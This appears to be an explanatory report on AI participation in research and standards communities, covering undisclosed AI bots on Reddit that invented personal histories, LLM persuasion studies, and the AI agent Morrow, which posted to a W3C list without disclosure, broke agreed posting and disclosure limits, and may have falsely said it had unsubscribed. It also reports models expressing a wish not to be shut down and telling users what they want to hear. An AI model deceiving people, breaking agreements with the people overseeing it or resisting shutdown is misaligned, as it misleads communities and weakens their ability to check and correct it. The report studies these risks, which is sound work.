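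The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* now limits how many papers each author can submit per year. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began accepting survey articles only if they had already passed peer review. Both policies can hurt newcomers. A student's paper may have to wait because a supervisor has used up a quota, and a researcher without connections can no longer get noticed by posting a good survey before it is reviewed. Quotas also do little to stop people who submit under many names. Nobody has tested whether reviewers with fewer papers use LLMs less. About three quarters of the ICML reviewers who used one said that it saved them time, and saving time would still be tempting with three papers to review instead of five.

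### Sponsors for agents and proof of personhood

Mailing lists can't use most of these remedies, because they have no papers to mark or submissions to reject, and their administrators often don't know who the members are. In the W3C debate about bots in April 2026, Quin (2026) suggested adding a condition to the list's sign-up page that anyone who sends a bot must be a participating member too, and that a bot nobody has sent may not read or post. Quin was concerned partly about patents. People who work on W3C standards sign intellectual property agreements, which a bot can't do, and a company could use a bot to steer a standard towards a patent it hadn't disclosed.

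Requiring a named sponsor would give critics someone to question and hold responsible, which the critics of Velvet Vale and MJ Rathbun lacked. The requirement would be a small burden for people who use an assistant openly, such as Chong Feng at the IETF, who is already a participant. It would be a larger one for people who rely on a pseudonym, since a sponsor nobody can identify isn't much use.

The rule's weakness is that it relies on agents and their operators to admit what they are. Velvet Vale signed up after AoIR had refused it, and MJ Rathbun's operator stayed hidden until after the attack. Quin expected the condition to stop only some bots, though it might also be useful in court.

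Quin also wished that participants needed a verified credential to show that they were human. A trusted body, such as a government or employer, would check that someone is a real person and issue a digital certificate, which the list's software would verify at sign-up. If each person could get only one certificate per list, an operator would need a different person for each account. That would have helped on the AFRINIC list, which had a set of suspicious anonymous accounts.

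A certificate proves that a person is responsible for the account, but it doesn't prove that they wrote the messages. That person can still paste in text from an LLM or let an agent run the whole account.

How much privacy people lose depends on what the certificate reveals. If it reveals a legal name, it ends the pseudonymous accounts that forums such as LessWrong depend on, and it may silence people who would be in trouble with an employer or government for what they write. A certificate could instead confirm only that its holder is a person. The list would then need some way to recognise a banned member who came back, such as a code that stays the same on that list but can't be linked to the person's accounts elsewhere. Somebody would still have to issue the certificates, and people whose documents the issuer doesn't accept, or who don't trust it with them, couldn't join a list that now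 asks only for an email address.

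## Could AI systems shape the debate about their own oversight?

AI systems can probably influence debates about how people should oversee AI, but no known case shows that they have changed a research community's view of the subject. The strongest evidence concerns people and companies that use AI to amplify their own views, and it comes from debates on other topics. A community's views could also plausibly shift if many honest users relied on a few models with similar biases, but researchers have hardly measured this. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI reviewers are fair to safety research. The evidence is weakest for AI agents pursuing their own aims. The nearest example is Morrow, an AI agent that posted to a W3C mailing list about controls on AI agents in April 2026. It caused a lot of trouble, but it argued for more checks on agents.

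### A secret experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, people post an opinion they accept may be flawed and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without disclosing it. According to Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, they started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 had received shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The other 13 stayed active, and the bots posted about 1,700 comments in all. The moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

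The researchers called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible on a forum with 7,000 daily posts. On a small technical mailing list that normally gets 30 messages a day, the same number of comments would make up a quarter to a third of the total.

The accounts invented personal histories to support their arguments. One claimed to be a rape victim, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes an account that argued about immigration by describing a Hispanic wife and her relatives, none of whom existed. The researchers' planned prompt told the model not to lie about facts, but allowed it to invent a persona with past experiences. The researchers also reviewed the comments for harmful or unethical content before posting them, so they presumably thought the invented relatives were acceptable.

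According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments changed the original poster's mind three to six times as often as human comments did. Willison doubts that this comparison is fair, because someone who can invent a suitable life story may have an advantage over someone limited to their own. The result is therefore a poor measure of how well LLMs argue, but it is still a useful warning about undisclosed agents, since a dishonest operator would let them invent things too.

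The university's ethics committee had said the study would be "exceptionally" challenging. It had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, and later said the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. They argued that people who know about an experiment don't behave as they would with a real manipulator. The moderators replied that this didn't justify experimenting on people who hadn't agreed, and complained to the university.

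The university at first defended the project, saying it yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer then announced "formal legal demands". Two days later, the university said it would investigate and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult the communities concerned. The researchers decided not to publish, as the moderators had asked, but this also makes the claimed effect hard for anyone else to check.

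### Persuasion studies and public consultations

Experiments with willing participants have also shown that LLMs can change political opinions. In a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 LLMs. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less. The most persuasive versions made many factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong than in less persuasive versions.

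In a study published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had LLMs argue for candidates before national elections. The models moved opposing voters by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and by about 10 in Canada and Poland. Most people's views on licensing AI developers are less firm than their views on Donald Trump, so opinions about AI rules may be easier to change.

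Labelling AI-written arguments may not make them much less persuasive. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy. The messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled. Disclosure still helps readers work out whom to hold responsible.

All these participants were members of the public who briefly used an LLM or read a single message. Specialists who have argued about a protocol for years are probably harder to persuade, and on a public list they also read other members' objections. But a standards group may have only a few dozen active members, so someone would need to persuade far fewer people.

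Public consultations are another target, because anyone can respond and officials rarely know who the respondents are. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of today's models, to write 1,001 comments, which he submitted to a US government consultation on Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and people Weiss tested couldn't tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials what he had done.

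There seems to be no documented case of AI-written comments flooding a consultation on AI rules. Perhaps nobody has tried, or agencies don't check. Officials are supposed to weigh arguments instead of counting comments, much as IETF chairs do, so a thousand versions of one argument shouldn't matter more than one, though someone would still have to spend time reading them.

### Honest users and models that lean the same way

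An LLM can influence people's opinions even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people tended to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had also moved towards it.

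Manu Sporny may have noticed a similar effect on the W3C list, where he couldn't always tell members' opinions from their LLMs'. An assistant can also affect what its user reads. Chong Feng reads the original messages in the IETF threads that an assistant picks out, but can't weigh an objection in a thread the assistant never showed.

Whether undisclosed AI participants would push a community in one direction depends on how much the models agree with each other. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested early models with thousands of questions, including some about the models' own oversight. Models with more training from human feedback more often expressed a wish not to be shut down. Larger models also tended to repeat the user's stated opinion. A model that did this would deepen existing divisions, because it would tell both supporters and opponents of a law that they were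 right. A leaning shared by the models would move the whole community only if it was stronger than their tendency to agree with users.

Those models are long obsolete, and choosing an answer about shutdown is very different from slanting someone's draft on AI law. There are few comparable tests of current models on questions such as whether governments should license AI developers. A good test would have each model write the best case for and against the same law. Judges who didn't know which model wrote each case could then assess whether one side's was weaker. The test should also vary which company the law would affect most, to check whether a model favors its own developer. Developers have a conflict of interest here even if they never deliberately train a model to take positions on regulation.

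A shared lean would matter more if Carvalho (2026) is right that LLMs will soon write most of the content of standards. Carvalho thinks this is nothing to fear, because people will still present use cases and keep complexity under control. But a standard's effect can depend on whether one sentence uses "must" or "should", and people can correct a slanted choice only if they notice it. Position papers exist to influence opinion in the field, and LLMs already seem to have written much of the text in many of those submitted to NeurIPS.

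### AI reviewers and safety research

AI reviewers could hold back safety research without persuading anyone. Models from different companies make many of the same reviewing mistakes. If they all undervalued papers on a topic such as shutting down misbehaving agents, an area chair would see several apparently independent reviewers recommend rejection.

No published result shows such a bias. The closest evidence is the experiment on disclosures of AI use, in which no AI reviewer noticeably favoured papers credited to an AI agent and some marked them down. That is only weak evidence of how AI reviewers would treat a paper about restricting AI systems.

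Researchers could test this by writing two versions of each safety paper, with opposite conclusions and equally strong evidence, and comparing the scores a model gives them. They would need similar pairs from an unrelated field as well, because the model may give higher scores to papers that report success in any field. The hardest part would be reversing a conclusion without making the evidence stronger or weaker.

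### How Morrow joined the W3C list

On 3 April 2026, Alex Tweeddale was seeking final approval from the W3C's Credentials Community Group for a specification on attaching files to digital identifiers. Morrow (2026) replied, praising part of the work and suggesting a short binding note on file formats. The message ended with a name, an email address and a website, but no disclosure that an AI had written it. Tweeddale (2026) thanked Morrow for the "good feedback". He turned down the binding note but offered to add a sentence on the subject, and to reference an implementation guide if Morrow wrote one. Morrow delivered the guide 71 minutes later.

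Four seconds later, Klomp (2026) asked Tweeddale whether he knew he was "talking with a bot". Morrow confirmed this about two minutes later, apparently without having disclosed it before. It described itself as an AI agent that ran continuously and took part under its own name, "not as a human proxy", and said it would respect a decision to keep agents off the list. Tweeddale later wrote that he had realised Morrow was an AI.

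That afternoon, Sporny (2026) told Morrow to post at most once a week, on one topic and in two paragraphs, because nobody could keep up with its messages. Morrow agreed within minutes and added that it would send nothing more until the community had decided whether it wanted agents. A few hours later, Rowat pointed out that it had already sent two more posts of seven paragraphs each. He repeated the limit and added, as an experiment, that Morrow should open each post by stating that it was an autonomous agent and should stop using words such as "I" and "my".

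Morrow admitted the breach and accepted the conditions in just over a minute. It said it had thought the weekly limit applied to each thread separately, which doesn't fit its promise to send nothing at all. Less than 90 minutes later, Morrow broke the new agreement too, in a long post that used "I" and didn't begin by identifying its author as an agent. By then it had sent at least nine messages in under nine hours. The W3C's archive index (2026) lists about 30 messages for the whole day.

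In *Participation of Autonomous Agent Morrow in CCG list*, Klomp (2026) told the agent, Morrow, to unsubscribe and said people would contact its developer if they wanted its input. Morrow started a new thread the next morning, and Sporny asked the chairs to ban it for "drowning out the human participants with LLM slop".

On 5 April, Morrow introduced itself again as if for the first time and claimed to have subscribed the day before. It may have lost its record of the earlier exchanges. Andrieu emailed Morrow asking it to unsubscribe, and it replied that it had, though he wondered whether this was true (Andrieu, 2026). The chairs had meanwhile run into problems with the list's moderation tools. On 8 April, Alkhraishi announced on behalf of the chairs that the existing rule against bots "will not be changing".

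### What Morrow argued

Several of Morrow's posts were about the Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP), a proposal by Siri Dalugoda of the company Helixar. Suppose a person asks an AI agent to analyse sales figures, and the agent passes part of the job to other agents. HDP keeps a signed record of what the person asked for and what each agent reportedly did, so an auditor can later work out where something went wrong.

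Morrow saw a gap in this. Someone who receives permission to do a job is still the same person the next day, but an AI agent with the same name may by then be running on a newer model, or may have lost details when its software shortened its memory. Morrow proposed recording the agent's behavioural state when a person grants the permission and comparing it with the agent's state when it uses the permission. If the two differed too much, the system could refuse the request.

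This would have added a check on agents. But Morrow also kept promoting lifecycle_class, a data format it had developed. Morrow described it in *HDP — Syntelos + lifecycle_class* as a way to label stored data by type, such as identity or compliance data. These labels wouldn't show whether an agent's behaviour had changed, and Morrow's posts about the proposal didn't explain how anyone would measure that.

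Karp answered that people's behaviour also changes, for example after a sleepless night or a fight with a spouse. He accepted that someone could shut an agent down and start a different LLM under the same identity, and saw this as a reason to place trust in the person who gave the agent its task. Dalugoda (2026) agreed and wanted to keep accountability with that person "without trying to police internal behavioral drift".

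Karp's answer is the better basis for accountability, because people can question or sue an owner. But Morrow raised a real problem. An owner may not know that an update has changed how an agent behaves, and holding the owner responsible afterwards won't undo the damage. Morrow's own conduct on the list illustrates this, since its promises disappeared even though its name stayed the same.

### Who ran Morrow, and did it change anything?

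Nobody on the list seems to have established who ran the agent. Morrow's public page names no operator, though it mentions private "operator notes". *Morrow Agent Memory*, a description of its memory files, lists a file for messages to or from an operator. A person therefore probably supervised the agent to some extent, but neither source shows whether that person chose or even read its arguments.

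The one other lead on Morrow's operator is *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026), an IETF Internet-Draft. The IETF's record lists both authors under an organisation called the AI Internet Foundation. This connects Morrow with an organisation but doesn't identify Morrow's operator, because a co-author need not be the operator.

The draft never mentions that one of its authors is an AI. It proposes signed receipts in which an agent states what it did and what the result was, so that others can check. This too would increase oversight, but each receipt is the agent's own account. The draft concedes that there won't always be outside evidence to test it.

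Morrow may have briefly influenced how Dalugoda described HDP. About an hour after Morrow proposed logging an agent's behavioural state, Dalugoda wrote that HDP logged the "observed behavioral state" at each step. But a day later, Dalugoda supported a ban or a strict limit and accused the bot of "aggressively pushing its own agenda".

The October revision of the *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) has an optional field to identify an agent's model or program, but none for its behaviour. It credits Karp and three other people for their reviews and doesn't mention Morrow. It also forbids using an HDP record to decide whether to let an agent act, because Karp had warned that a second system of access control would be a hazard. Morrow had wanted nearly the opposite, a check that could stop an agent at the moment of action. The revision calls for software outside an agent's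 control to record what the agent does where possible, since an agent's own account is only as reliable as the agent.

Morrow's clearest effect was on how the group spent its time. Within days, the chairs asked for views on LLMs and agents, and their request drew more than 40 messages in two weeks. Most members who commented on Morrow itself wanted it to stop, so if it was trying to win them over to AI participation, it did badly.

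### Human interests and useful outsiders

Morrow's critics had interests too. Dalugoda's message supporting a ban also claimed that the episode "perfectly illustrates" the need for HDP, Dalugoda's own proposal. People have long used standards lists and consultations to promote their own interests, sometimes much less openly. New York's attorney general found that when the US Federal Communications Commission consulted on internet regulation in 2017, the broadband industry paid for a campaign that submitted millions of comments in the names of people who hadn't agreed to them. An AI that argues for its owner's product makes this kind of promotion easier, but the remedy is still to find out who is paying and to judge the argument carefully.

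This is a good reason not to treat every AI contribution as a threat to oversight. Volume is still a concern, because a company that once needed a hundred employees to repeat an objection may now need only one. Members can also ask an employee about a conflict of interest, but they couldn't ask Morrow's operator, who never appeared.

A disclosed AI contributor may also raise a point that people have missed. LessWrong's exception for agents with important information depends on that possibility, and Tweeddale thought the gap Morrow had found in his specification was "theoretically real". Kendal (2026) argued that the question was "whether we can maintain accountability, provenance, and trust" when agents take part, and that a group working on digital credentials was unusually well qualified to answer it. The chairs were more concerned about mistakes, warning that LLMs can be subtly wrong in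 technical documents and that such errors are easy to miss in long-winded text. Even a useful point from an agent therefore needs someone willing to check it, and within a day Morrow had exhausted much of the group's willingness to do so.

### Telling a pattern from a coincidence

Rowat supported the ban and was "90% sure it's coincidental" that the bot was posting in threads about what AI agents should be allowed to do, but he was still troubled. Even if Morrow had no intention of interfering with standards for its own constraints, he asked, "what if a bot did? And wasn't telling us?" He thought a standards list would be an important place for such a bot to come, and that one might already be there.

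Morrow described itself as working on agent identity, which is a more ordinary explanation for its joining discussions of that subject than coincidence or a hidden aim. It also posted at length about Tweeddale's specification, which had little to do with controlling AI.

What Morrow asked for should lower the suspicion further. Suppose an agent that wanted weaker controls would have been only a quarter as likely as an innocent one to propose an extra check on agents. Starting from the 10% that Rowat left open, the chance of a hidden aim becomes

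(0.1 × 0.25) ÷ (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.027

or about 3%. The figure of a quarter is only a guess. A cunning agent might propose a check that it expected to pass, or one that distracted people from a better one. Still, the content of the proposal is evidence, and here it points away from an attempt to escape oversight.

Finding more agents like Morrow wouldn't establish a pattern. If 200 agents each joined a thread at random, and one thread in 20 was about controlling AI, about ten would end up in such a thread by chance. Many more would if their operators had told them to follow AI news. It would be more worrying if agents with different operators, and no instructions on the subject, kept arguing for weaker oversight of AI but not of, say, banks. It would also be a bad sign if agents that usually disclosed that they were AI didn't do so in these discussions.

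Even then, outsiders would have trouble telling an agent's own aim from its operator's, as the study of Moltbook showed. They would need the agent's instructions and logs. Christoph (2026) suggested a code of conduct under which AI-written messages would identify the model and include the entire context it had used, so that readers could "infer intent or ignorance". These disclosures would expose a crude instruction to argue for a company's product. But the code relies on operators being honest, and the full context could contain private emails or be too long for anyone to read.

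With the logs, researchers could rerun the agent. They would give many copies the same instructions and real threads, some about controlling AI and others equally technical but unrelated, and record what each copy argued for. They could then repeat the test with other models. If the push for weaker oversight disappeared with a different model, the original model would be the likely source. If it persisted with every model but disappeared when the researchers changed the operator's instructions, the likely source would be the instructions. Outside researchers can't run this test for Morrow because its operator has kept the logs private.
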